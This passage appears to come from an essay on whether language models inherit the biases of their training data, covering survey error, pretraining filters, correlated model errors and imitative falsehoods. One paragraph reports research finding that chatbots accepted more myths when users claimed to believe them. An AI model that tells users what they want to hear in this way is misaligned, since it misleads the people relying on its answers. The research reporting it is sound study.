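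The smallest survey did best because of how it found people. Axios–Ipsos used a panel that Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of home addresses, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The Facebook survey invited the site's active users. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and their share of the Facebook sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low even after the survey's adjustments, which didn't account for education.

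The Census Bureau adjusted its survey for education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points. Within each group, the people who answered must have differed from those who didn't. They might have trusted the government more, but that is hard to confirm with a survey that distrustful people ignore.

Surveys in other countries had similar errors. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey that typically had 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, and a smaller one, with 2,700, was still off by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys, most of which overestimated vaccination, and found a median error of 9.8 points.

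The Facebook survey eventually did better at comparing states. By May 2021, its ranking of US states by vaccination rate was similar to the CDC's, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match). Two months earlier, the correlation was only 0.31, so anyone relying on the ranking would have needed the official figures to know when to trust it.

### What a language model can do that a survey average can't

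Meng's formula describes the error of a single average in which every answer counts equally. Pretraining doesn't produce such an average, because a model predicts from text that often contains clues about who is writing and where. A model can learn to predict different claims about vitamins in medical journals than in diet forums, even if the corpus contains a hundred forum posts for every journal article.

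Some of the bias in a sample can be corrected if we know who says what. Suppose 90% of the posts about a wind farm come from city residents, 80% of whom support it, and 10% come from country residents, 30% of whom support it. The average over all posts is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%. If the population is half urban and half rural, the corrected figure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%. A model that has learned both groups' opinions could make this correction if it also has the population figures, which may be on a government web page in the same corpus.

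The Census Bureau's survey shows how this correction can fail. It assumes that country residents who post online think like those who don't, which no one can confirm from the posts. Many posts also contain no clue about where their authors live. A model that could make the correction won't necessarily do so when someone simply asks whether people like the wind farm, because pretraining rewards it for matching the mixture of text in the corpus, which here is the 75%.

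Learning a fact, unlike measuring opinion, doesn't require a representative sample. The corpus needs to contain reliable text on the subject, and the model needs to be able to learn from it. A model can learn the melting point of lead, for example, without text from a representative sample of the world's chemists. Arabic's 0.7% share of a two-billion-page crawl underrepresents the number of people who speak it, but that is still about 14 million pages.

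General knowledge also tends to appear in many places, so a crawler can miss a lot of sites without missing the facts on them. Common Crawl cites a 2025 study that found models had almost the same general knowledge whether or not they were trained on sites that refuse crawlers. This finding is less reassuring for knowledge that exists in only one place. If only farmers who speak a language with no web pages know a treatment for a crop disease, someone would have to ask them about it, because giving more weight to existing pages won't add it to the corpus.

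## Does filtering web text make it more neutral?

Developers discard much of what a crawler collects before they train a model on the rest. Every filter relies on someone's idea of good text, but an unfiltered crawl isn't neutral either, and a lot of it is hardly writing at all.

### What an unfiltered crawl contains

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) points out that a raw crawl is full of page code, pornography, hate speech and privacy policies that sites have copied from one another. The English-language filter for *Dolma* (2024), a public corpus of three trillion tokens, removed 61.7% of the crawled data by size. Another step removed about 70% of paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation menus.

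A developer who skipped these steps would give the most weight to whoever publishes the most, including spammers. So using the unprocessed crawl is also a choice about how much weight to give each source, and probably a bad one.

The Dolma team calls the criteria in its own and other developers' filters "inherently ideological". That seems too strong for a rule that deletes menus from web pages, but more plausible for a filter that judges how people write.

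### How the main filters work

A word blocklist is the simplest kind of filter. The developer removes any document or sentence that contains a listed word, so whoever compiled the list decided which text counts as good. Google filtered its C4 corpus with a list of mostly sexual terms known as the Shutterstock list.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran this list over Common Crawl sentences that mention people by name. Its most frequent matches included "sex", "porn", "nude" and "dick", which is also short for Richard. The most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of slurs, included "slave", "blacks" and even "married to". Matching words against either list can't separate insults from writing about the history of slavery.

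Blocklists also miss a lot of toxic language. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked C4, which had already been filtered with a blocklist, and found toxic language in 0.01% of documents using another word list but in 5.75% using a trained classifier. The classifier may have overcounted, since one flagged sentence made the whole document count as toxic.

Another kind of filter is a classifier that recognises text resembling a trusted source. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish reference texts from random pages in the crawl. The reference texts came from Wikipedia, books and web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. OpenAI chose these sources, but Reddit users' votes helped determine which web pages were included. Gururangan and colleagues note that 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were men.

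If such a classifier works perfectly, a document's score is

score = p_ref / (p_ref + p_crawl)

Here p_ref is how common that kind of document is among the reference texts, and p_crawl is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose biographies make up 20% of the references and 10% of the crawl, while physics explanations make up 5% of the references and 0.5% of the crawl. A biography scores 20/(20 + 10) = 0.67 and a physics explanation scores 5/(5 + 0.5) = 0.91. Biographies are more common in the references, but physics explanations score higher because the crawl contains so few of them.

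A perplexity filter uses a small language model, often one trained on Wikipedia, to measure how predictable a document is. For a document of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The developer keeps documents with low perplexity, so good text is whatever resembles the text the small model learned from. Garbled text has high perplexity, but so may a poem or a transcript of someone speaking in dialect.

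More recently, developers have used large language models to grade documents. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team trained a smaller classifier to imitate the grades, kept pages that scored at least 3, and called the result FineWeb-Edu. Llama 3's prompt defined good text as useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses this prompt for other languages, adding only the name of the language.

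The people who wrote those instructions decided what Llama should look for, but Llama's training determined how it applied them. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the classifier's scores in all 26 subject areas tested. Human graders who followed the same instructions scored pages 0.77 points lower than Llama did, on average. That gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the study used pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

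Outsiders often can't tell which filters a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and listed GPT-4, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports mention no method of filtering out harmful text.

### What "quality" measures

Quality filters improve models' scores on standard tests. FineWeb-Edu is a filtered subset of the FineWeb corpus. Training on it instead of FineWeb raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

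Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that the filtered pages' resemblance to the trusted references mostly does not explain why filtering improves test scores. They trained models with 350 million parameters on more and less strictly filtered text. Stricter filtering generally improved test scores, but with two of the reference sets it eventually made models worse than a model trained on the whole crawl at predicting the reference texts themselves.

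In another experiment, they built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of test questions correctly, while a model trained on crawl pages that a classifier selected using the same set answered 53.8% correctly. They conclude that a filter helps mainly by removing bad text. Some of the reference text resembles the noise in the crawl, and the filter gives this a low score too.

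A filter that removes noise doesn't necessarily remove falsehoods. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. This isn't surprising, because a false news story can use the same vocabulary and sentence structure as a true one.

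Quality filters can be no better than chance at removing toxic text. One that Stranisci and Hardmeier trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but left about 90% of those that other filters had flagged as toxic. Removing 15% at random would have left about 85% of them.

### Whose writing do filters remove?

Gururangan and colleagues also ran the rebuilt GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They compared the average score of each school's articles with census figures for the area. Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, as did larger schools.

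Each effect was modest. In an analysis of 968 schools that held the other factors constant, any one of these differences went with a score about one percentage point higher:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
- houses worth twice as much
- four times as many students

The effects add up, however. A school in a county that is 70 points more urban, in a neighbourhood with 34 points more graduates and houses worth four times as much, would score about 9 points higher. But all the factors in the analysis together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

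Schools with more money may produce better-edited newspapers, so the study doesn't establish that the filter was wrong about any particular article. But the filter also gave lower scores to opinion pieces that used "I" or "you", and that stylistic choice is weak evidence of whether a piece is informative.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 newer filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. The study compared the filters' scores for web documents that software had labelled as this variety with their scores for documents labelled as mainstream white English. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference, so a formal reference doesn't always produce this bias.

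The labels are a serious weakness in this evidence. The filter test used documents that the software rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of the variety in less than a third of the documents rated that highly. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Filters are supposed to remove such lists, so they probably remove less genuine dialect than the test suggests.

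By the same study's figures, C4's blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled as African American Language. Some of this was intended, because the removed text included more material that the native speakers considered stereotyped or inappropriate. However, they rarely agreed about which texts were stereotyped.

### An audit of four filters

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or region of origin. They tested the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, two toxicity classifiers and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, whose gender matches their sex at birth. It also flagged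 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't measure how much of all writing about transgender people the list would delete. If the filters together flagged 100 out of 1,000 sentences about transgender people, for example, the Shutterstock list would have flagged 77 of them, or 7.7% of the total. The gap between the groups could also be partly because other filters flagged fewer sentences about transgender people, as Hatebase did.

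Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. One classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart. The students agreed 85% of the time, but two people can't represent everyone who might object to a text. The team had also deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the students would probably keep less than 88.5% of flagged text in general.

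The filters also let harmful text through. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, one guardrail classified 2,948 as toxic or demeaning to a group.

Filters don't all disadvantage the same people. When Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter on pages popular with Reddit users, it removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. A developer who combined several filters might cancel out some of these differences, but would have to measure the result to know.

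### Where should the threshold go?

Most classifiers give each document a score, so someone must choose the score at which to remove it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 documents, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless, and considers three thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents kept | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 60 | 5 |
| Medium | 70 | 30 | 45 |
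| Strict | 95 | 5 | 270 |

The lenient threshold makes the fewest mistakes, 60 + 5 = 65, compared with 75 for the medium one and 275 for the strict one. But this count gives equal weight to keeping a harmful document and losing a harmless one. If keeping a harmful document is five times as bad, the totals become 305, 195 and 295, and the medium threshold is best. If it is 20 times as bad, they become 1,205, 645 and 370, and the strict threshold is best.

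In general, if keeping a harmful document is r times as bad as removing a harmless one, the developer should remove a document when its probability of being harmful is greater than

1 / (1 + r)

The cut-off is 50% for r = 1 and about 5% for r = 20. The 1,000 documents can help estimate the probability, but they don't give the value of r. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", and they disagree about whether scientists should weigh the consequences of such mistakes when they draw conclusions.

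A developer who looked only at the overall error rate would also miss differences between groups. Suppose 50 of the 900 harmless documents are about transgender people, and the medium threshold removes 20 of those and 25 of the other 850. The threshold would then wrongly remove 40% of the harmless documents about transgender people but only about 3% of the rest.

### Are values unavoidable?

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas extends her argument about classifying rat tumours to all research that guides decisions. She argues that scientists doing this research have to weigh the consequences of being wrong. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. She thinks scientists should be just as open about which mistakes they are trying to avoid.

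Douglas argues that scientists can't escape the problem by reporting how uncertain they are and leaving the decision to someone else, because they must first judge whether their estimate of the uncertainty is reliable enough to report. RedPajama-v2, another public corpus, comes close to this approach by providing quality scores for its documents and letting each developer decide what to remove. This is an improvement because other people can see the choice and make it differently, but somebody still had to decide which scores to provide.

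Douglas does not allow values to replace evidence. Under her rule, a developer may demand more certainty before keeping a page with instructions for making a weapon, but may not treat a page's unwelcome politics as evidence that it is false.

The philosopher Stegenga, in *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, defends the ideal of science free from value judgments. He warns against abandoning it with the example of Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet biologist who promoted a theory of genetics that suited communist politics. The resulting farm policies killed millions. Stegenga accepts that values influence how scientists carry out their research, and that scientists have a responsibility to consider the consequences of mistakes, but he rejects letting values influence the conclusion itself.

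For filters, the two positions are closer than they look. Choosing a threshold is a decision about what to do, so Stegenga could accept that it depends on values. He could still insist that anyone who compiles the table of errors should get the same results. Separating the two steps works well for a filter that removes navigation menus, because people can agree on what a menu is.

Counting a filter's mistakes works less well for harmful text, because someone must first decide which text is harmful. In the audit of the four filters, the students wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the ads treated women as goods, and to keep others because removing them would make sex workers invisible. Such judgments affect the error counts before anyone chooses a threshold. Douglas has the better argument here, but that doesn't mean every filter is equally arbitrary.

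### More accurate but less representative

Filtering can make a model more accurate while narrowing whose writing it learns from, as it did with FineWeb-Edu. Software used by Deas and colleagues labelled about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth of the share. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu can still score higher on tests because learning a fact doesn't require a representative sample.

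But the improvement depends on what the test covers. FineWeb-Edu's filter selected material suitable for schools, and ARC consists of school science questions. Deas and colleagues point out that standard tests are unlikely to contain African American Language, so these tests wouldn't show whether a model had become worse at understanding it. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study of models trained on captioned images. Keeping only English captions raised the models' scores on tests centred on Western countries but made them worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

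Filtering can even make a model worse at recognising the kind of text the developer removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that models trained without toxic text were less accurate at identifying it.

Filtering is also more likely to distort answers to questions about opinion than answers to questions about physical facts. In the wind farm example, 80% of city residents and 30% of country residents supported the project, or 55% overall if the two groups are the same size. Suppose each group writes 500 posts, and a quality filter keeps 60% of the city posts and 50% of the country posts. Support among the remaining 300 city posts and 250 country posts is (240 + 75) / 550 = 57%. Every remaining post is genuine, but average support has risen by two points. The same filter would not change the melting point of lead given on any page it kept.

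A filter is therefore most likely to improve accuracy when it removes noise, or text that repeats information found in the remaining pages. The danger is greatest when it removes information that the remaining pages lack. Patients on a forum might describe a drug's side effect in the first person, with poor spelling, long before it appears in a textbook. A filter that favours textbook prose could remove the only reports of it. Rewriting such posts faithfully instead of removing them might preserve the information, but no filter can add information that people never put online.

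## Can a model become more accurate than the people it learned from?

Filtering changes which sources a model learns from, but the remaining sources still make mistakes. According to premise (4) of the objection, a model inherits the bias of its data, so it should repeat those mistakes. Whether it does depends largely on whether the sources make the same mistakes, as a simple vote shows.

If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

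By the same arithmetic, if 60% of a population share a misconception and 101 people from it vote, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Adding more voters makes a wrong result even more likely.

The sources' average accuracy doesn't determine how accurate their majority vote will be. Suppose everyone gets a third of the quiz questions right, and each person has a 40% chance of getting each of the rest right. Average accuracy is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 60%, as before. But the majority gets only about 2% of the harder questions right, so its overall score is about 35%, much worse than a typical voter's.

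### What averaging removes

For numerical estimates, a formula separates the errors that averaging removes from those it leaves. Suppose people estimate the height of a tower. Each estimate is the true height, plus an error b that everyone shares, plus a personal error that is zero on average. The personal errors have a standard deviation of σ, and r is the correlation between any two people's personal errors. The average of n estimates then has an expected squared error of

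b² + σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

*DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks, credits this result to Ueda and Nakano (1996). It takes two steps to derive:

1. The average is wrong by b plus the average of the personal errors. Those are zero on average, so the expected square is b² plus the variance of their average.
2. That variance is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of personal errors, divided by n². Pairing each person with themselves gives n terms of σ², and pairing different people gives n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r].

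Suppose everyone tends to guess 5 metres too high, so b = 5, and the personal errors have a spread of σ = 20 metres. The last column of this table is the square root of the expected squared error:

| Number of estimates | r | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 + 400 = 425 | 20.6 m |
| 10 | 0 | 25 + 40 = 65 | 8.1 m |
| 1,000 | 0 | 25 + 0.4 = 25.4 | 5.0 m |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 25 + 40.4 = 65.4 | 8.1 m |

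If people's personal errors are independent, the average of 1,000 people's estimates is about four times as accurate as one person's estimate. Almost all of the remaining error is the 5 metres they share, which adding more people would not reduce.

Even a small correlation between people's errors makes a crowd much less useful. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the effective number of independent sources as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of sources and r is the correlation. For 1,000 people and r = 0.1, this is about 10, and it can never exceed 1/r. A correlation like this could arise if people copied from one another. They would then be wrong in the same direction about any one tower, though the direction would vary from tower to tower. For any single tower, the copied error does as much damage as a shared bias. *Decision System Engineering*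 (2026) makes the same point about panels of judges and adds that language models trained on the same data share a large part of their errors.

The b in the formula is the bias of the whole group, which can be zero even if every member is biased. If half the people guess 5 metres too high and half guess 5 metres too low, their biases cancel. This is a counterexample to premise (4), because the average is unbiased even though every source is biased. But the biases have to balance around the truth, and giving two sides equal space doesn't ensure that. If one group correctly reports 100 metres and another reports 120, their average is 110, which is 10 metres too high.

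### Models that fail together

Developers train language models on much of the same text, so panels of these models show how much shared errors matter in practice. Voting sometimes works well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier forecasting study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. That study used only 31 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

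Majority voting can also do worse than the best member of the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. The majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

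No method of choosing among a panel's answers can help if all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. Estimating the share of problems that every model fails from how often pairs of models failed together gives only about 2%. Some of the 17 might have wrong answers in the answer key, which would look the same as every model failing.

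Better models and more varied panels don't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but made little difference to how many false claims both accepted. Much of the overlap comes from how often each model is wrong.

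### Why imitation isn't enough

A language model's training data can act like a panel. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model that learns only to imitate can outperform every source it imitates, an outcome they called transcendence.

In the basic setting, a randomly chosen source answers each question, and every source is equally likely to be chosen. With unlimited data, the model learns to give each answer with the same probability as a randomly chosen source. Its average score is therefore the average of the sources' scores, which can't be higher than the best source's score. If three sources score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores 60% on average.

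The model can do better if it stops copying the proportions exactly. When a language model produces text, a program picks each token at random using the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the program usually replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three chess moves probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The program picks the first move 40% of the time at T = 1, about 90% of the time at T = 0.1, and almost every time as T approaches zero.

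Choosing the most probable answer amounts to taking a vote, because the most probable answer is the one that the most sources gave. Suppose three players each face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one. Every player scores 2/3, and in each position two of the three find the right move. A model that copies the players' proportions also scores 2/3 on average, but one that always picks the most common move gets all three positions right, which no player did, without being told which moves are good.

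### Chess players rated below 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games from Lichess, a free website that rates its players. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and a third on games between players rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next move from a written record of each game, without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

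At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This put the 1000 model roughly 500 points above the highest-rated players it learned from, and a player with that advantage can expect to score more than nine points in ten games. The team measured the ratings in games against a chess engine it had calibrated using other programs, so the comparison with human players is indirect.

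Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions, probably ones where weak players tend to blunder. It raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose the engine's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed its sources. The team suggests that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. Stronger players may share gaps in understanding that a vote can't fill. As the theory predicts, the moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied than those in the other two. But the team could measure variety only in common positions, which excludes most of the middle of a game. This explanation therefore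 remains a hypothesis.

Zhang and colleagues say that their result concerns removing errors, and doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. A vote can recover a good move only if enough players already know it.

### Experts who each know a fifth of the facts

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways for a model to outperform its sources: denoising, selection and generalisation. They tested each by training models on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, so the models couldn't have learned its facts beforehand.

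Denoising is the kind of voting that worked in chess. In one test of it, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but close to 20% at temperature 1.

Sources who are usually wrong can produce a model that is usually right if their wrong answers differ. For a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts would give the correct answer. If the other 80 scatter their answers over hundreds of people or places, no wrong answer is likely to get more than a few votes, so the correct answer can win without a majority. But if those 80 experts divided evenly between two wrong answers, each would get 40 votes, more than the correct answer.

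Selection can work even when most sources share a misconception. The model follows sources that know the subject, though it isn't told which ones they are. It benefits if people write more about what they understand. When Abreu and colleagues had experts keep more closely to their own subjects, accuracy rose. With enough experts, a model could answer nearly every question correctly even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

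This depends heavily on non-experts keeping quiet. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time about a disease, while 50 other people are right 1% of the time and share the same false belief. In the experiment's strictest setting, a person's chance of stating a fact equals their accuracy on the subject. The expert contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 true statements on average, and the others contribute 50 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.5 false ones, so true statements are more common. In the loosest setting, everyone also has some chance of commenting on subjects they don't know. The expert's chance of commenting rises to 0.92 and everyone else's to about 0.21, so false statements outnumber true ones by about 12 to 1.

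The internet has both patterns. Few people without training write long articles about heart surgery, but many write about diets. A model may still be able to use signs of who is writing. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting documents and found that they favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. The experiment tested how models use documents in a prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about how they learn from a corpus.

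A model can generalise by combining facts that no single source contained. For example, one person may know which company Ana works for, and another may know which city that company is in. A model that learns both facts could work out which city Ana works in. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names often appeared together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose to over 60%. This is a modest result for questions that need only two facts, but it goes beyond voting because none of the sources had the answer.

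### Imitative falsehoods

Early large language models often learned popular errors from their sources. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely according to the model's training data, and distinguishes it from an ordinary mistake such as getting a multiplication wrong. More training should reduce ordinary mistakes, but it could increase imitative falsehoods, because a better imitator reproduces popular errors more faithfully.

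The TruthfulQA test has 817 questions on subjects including health, law and superstition. GPT-3, the best model tested, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

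The test exaggerated the problem in some ways. Lin and colleagues tested more than half of the questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which favoured small models that gave vague or irrelevant replies. Still, the mirror example shows that a model can get worse at answering a question as it gets better at imitation.

*AI Deception* (2023) reports that GPT-4 still answered fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. According to *DISCO* (2025), the test's creators have since removed outdated questions and recommended a version with two answer choices. Scores from different versions are therefore hard to compare.

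More recent models seem much less likely to repeat common myths. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four chatbots about 50 claims such as "We only use 10% of our brains." The chatbots rated 8% to 24% of the myths true, while people in earlier research rated 51% to 63% true. If models always inherited a population's most common beliefs, the chatbots' scores should have been closer to people's.

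However, the correct answer to all 50 questions was "false", so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have got a perfect score. Koopman and Zuccon also found that the chatbots generally accepted more myths if the user claimed to believe them. When the prompt included a passage arguing for the myth, one chatbot's acceptance rate rose to 65%.

Koopman and Zuccon couldn't determine why the chatbots did better than people. People who write about a famous myth may often explain that it is a myth, in which case a model could learn the correction from its data. Post-training may also have rewarded accurate answers. In either case, the truth was available to the model or its trainers, so the result doesn't show how a model would handle a misconception that nobody has corrected.

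*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) found that models don't steadily become better at telling what is true from what sounds true. As pretraining continued, they repeatedly switched between classifying claims by one and by the other. The researchers tested saved versions of models from different points in pretraining. They gave each version some obvious examples of true and false claims, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Ordinary measures of progress don't show the switching, so developers who rely on them could easily miss it.

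### When does the truth win in a mixture?

Researchers can study inheritance more directly by controlling how much of the training data is true and how much is false. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability.

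When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the total probability it gave to that solution and all the possible wrong ones, so it somewhat favored the truth even though truth and error were equally common. When a single false rule produced all the errors in problems of the same type, the share was 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, so the model had no real preference either way.

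In a further experiment with larger models, a hidden pattern determined the errors. Each problem had many possible wrong answers, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of them appeared in the corpus. These are the shares that the models gave to the correct solution:

| Type of error | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
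| One false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Wrong answer chosen by a learnable pattern | 43.4% | 43.7% |

A share below 50% in the last row doesn't mean the models preferred the false answer. In the smaller model, the correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer the pattern selected. Krestnikov can't tell whether the model had moved towards the false pattern or just become less sure of the correct arithmetic.

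A model that only copies its data can seem more accurate than the data if the correct answer is compared with just one wrong answer. Suppose the model matches its data by giving 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong answers. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any one wrong answer, but the model is still wrong half the time. Krestnikov mistakenly relied on this kind of comparison in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew several claims, including the claim that models filter out complicated false theories more strongly than simple ones.

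But this splitting helps a model that always gives its most probable answer, as it did with Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on a consistent false rule.

Frequency matters too. When the consistent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, models preferred it to the truth in 72% of comparisons, and when it produced 80%, they preferred it in 90%. By contrast, when there were four random errors for every correct solution, models gave the correct solution 36.1%, more than the 20% it would have received if they had copied the frequencies.

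These experiments suggest that training can reduce scattered errors, such as misremembered dates, but offers little protection against a mistake that everyone makes in the same way. However, the models tested were very different from commercial ones, as the largest had about 3 billion parameters and the main results concern artificial mathematics. In an exception to the main pattern, models preferred the truth to a false rule that added a constant to the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

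In a real corpus, a falsehood also appears alongside other text that can conflict with it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained existing models on artificial documents that supported invented facts. The models generally began to treat these facts as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but less plausible claims needed more, probably because they conflicted with more of what the models had already learned. Krestnikov's models, by contrast, had little other text that could conflict with a false rule.

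Most web text probably isn't false. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a language model checked 10,000 real training documents and found factual errors in 1.8% of them. About a third made no claims that it could classify as true or false. But a corpus can be mostly accurate and still be mostly wrong about one subject. The model also probably missed any errors it had learned from similar documents.

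A model can pass a fact-checking test and still act on a falsehood from its training data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents, then tested both their factual answers and decisions that depended on those facts. Later training on true documents restored the correct answers but not the correct decisions.

### Two worlds with the same corpus

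If every source shares an error, there may be no way to discover it from what they report. Suppose a tower is 100 metres tall and everyone overestimates its height by 5 metres, on top of their personal errors. In another world, the tower is 105 metres tall and there is no shared bias. If the personal errors are the same, people in both worlds will write down the same numbers.

This is called an identification problem. We can write each report as

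report = truth + shared error + personal error

If several reports share an error, they would all stay the same if the truth were higher by any amount and the shared error lower by that amount. Afrin and Shihab prove a version of this for panels of language models that score answers, and conclude that scores alone can't reveal an error that affects all the judges equally. Finding it requires external evidence or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

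More data doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, a learner should update its odds between world A and world B like this:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(reports | A) / P(reports | B)

Both worlds produce the reports with the same probability, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many reports there are. A learner might still favour the right world, but it wouldn't have learned that preference from the reports. For example, its inductive bias might favour round numbers, and the tower might really be 100 metres tall.

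Agreement between sources doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Scattered reports show that people have different personal errors, but tightly clustered reports could mean that everyone is accurate or that everyone is wrong in the same way. Dawid and Skene's method failed on the hairline fractures for the same reason.

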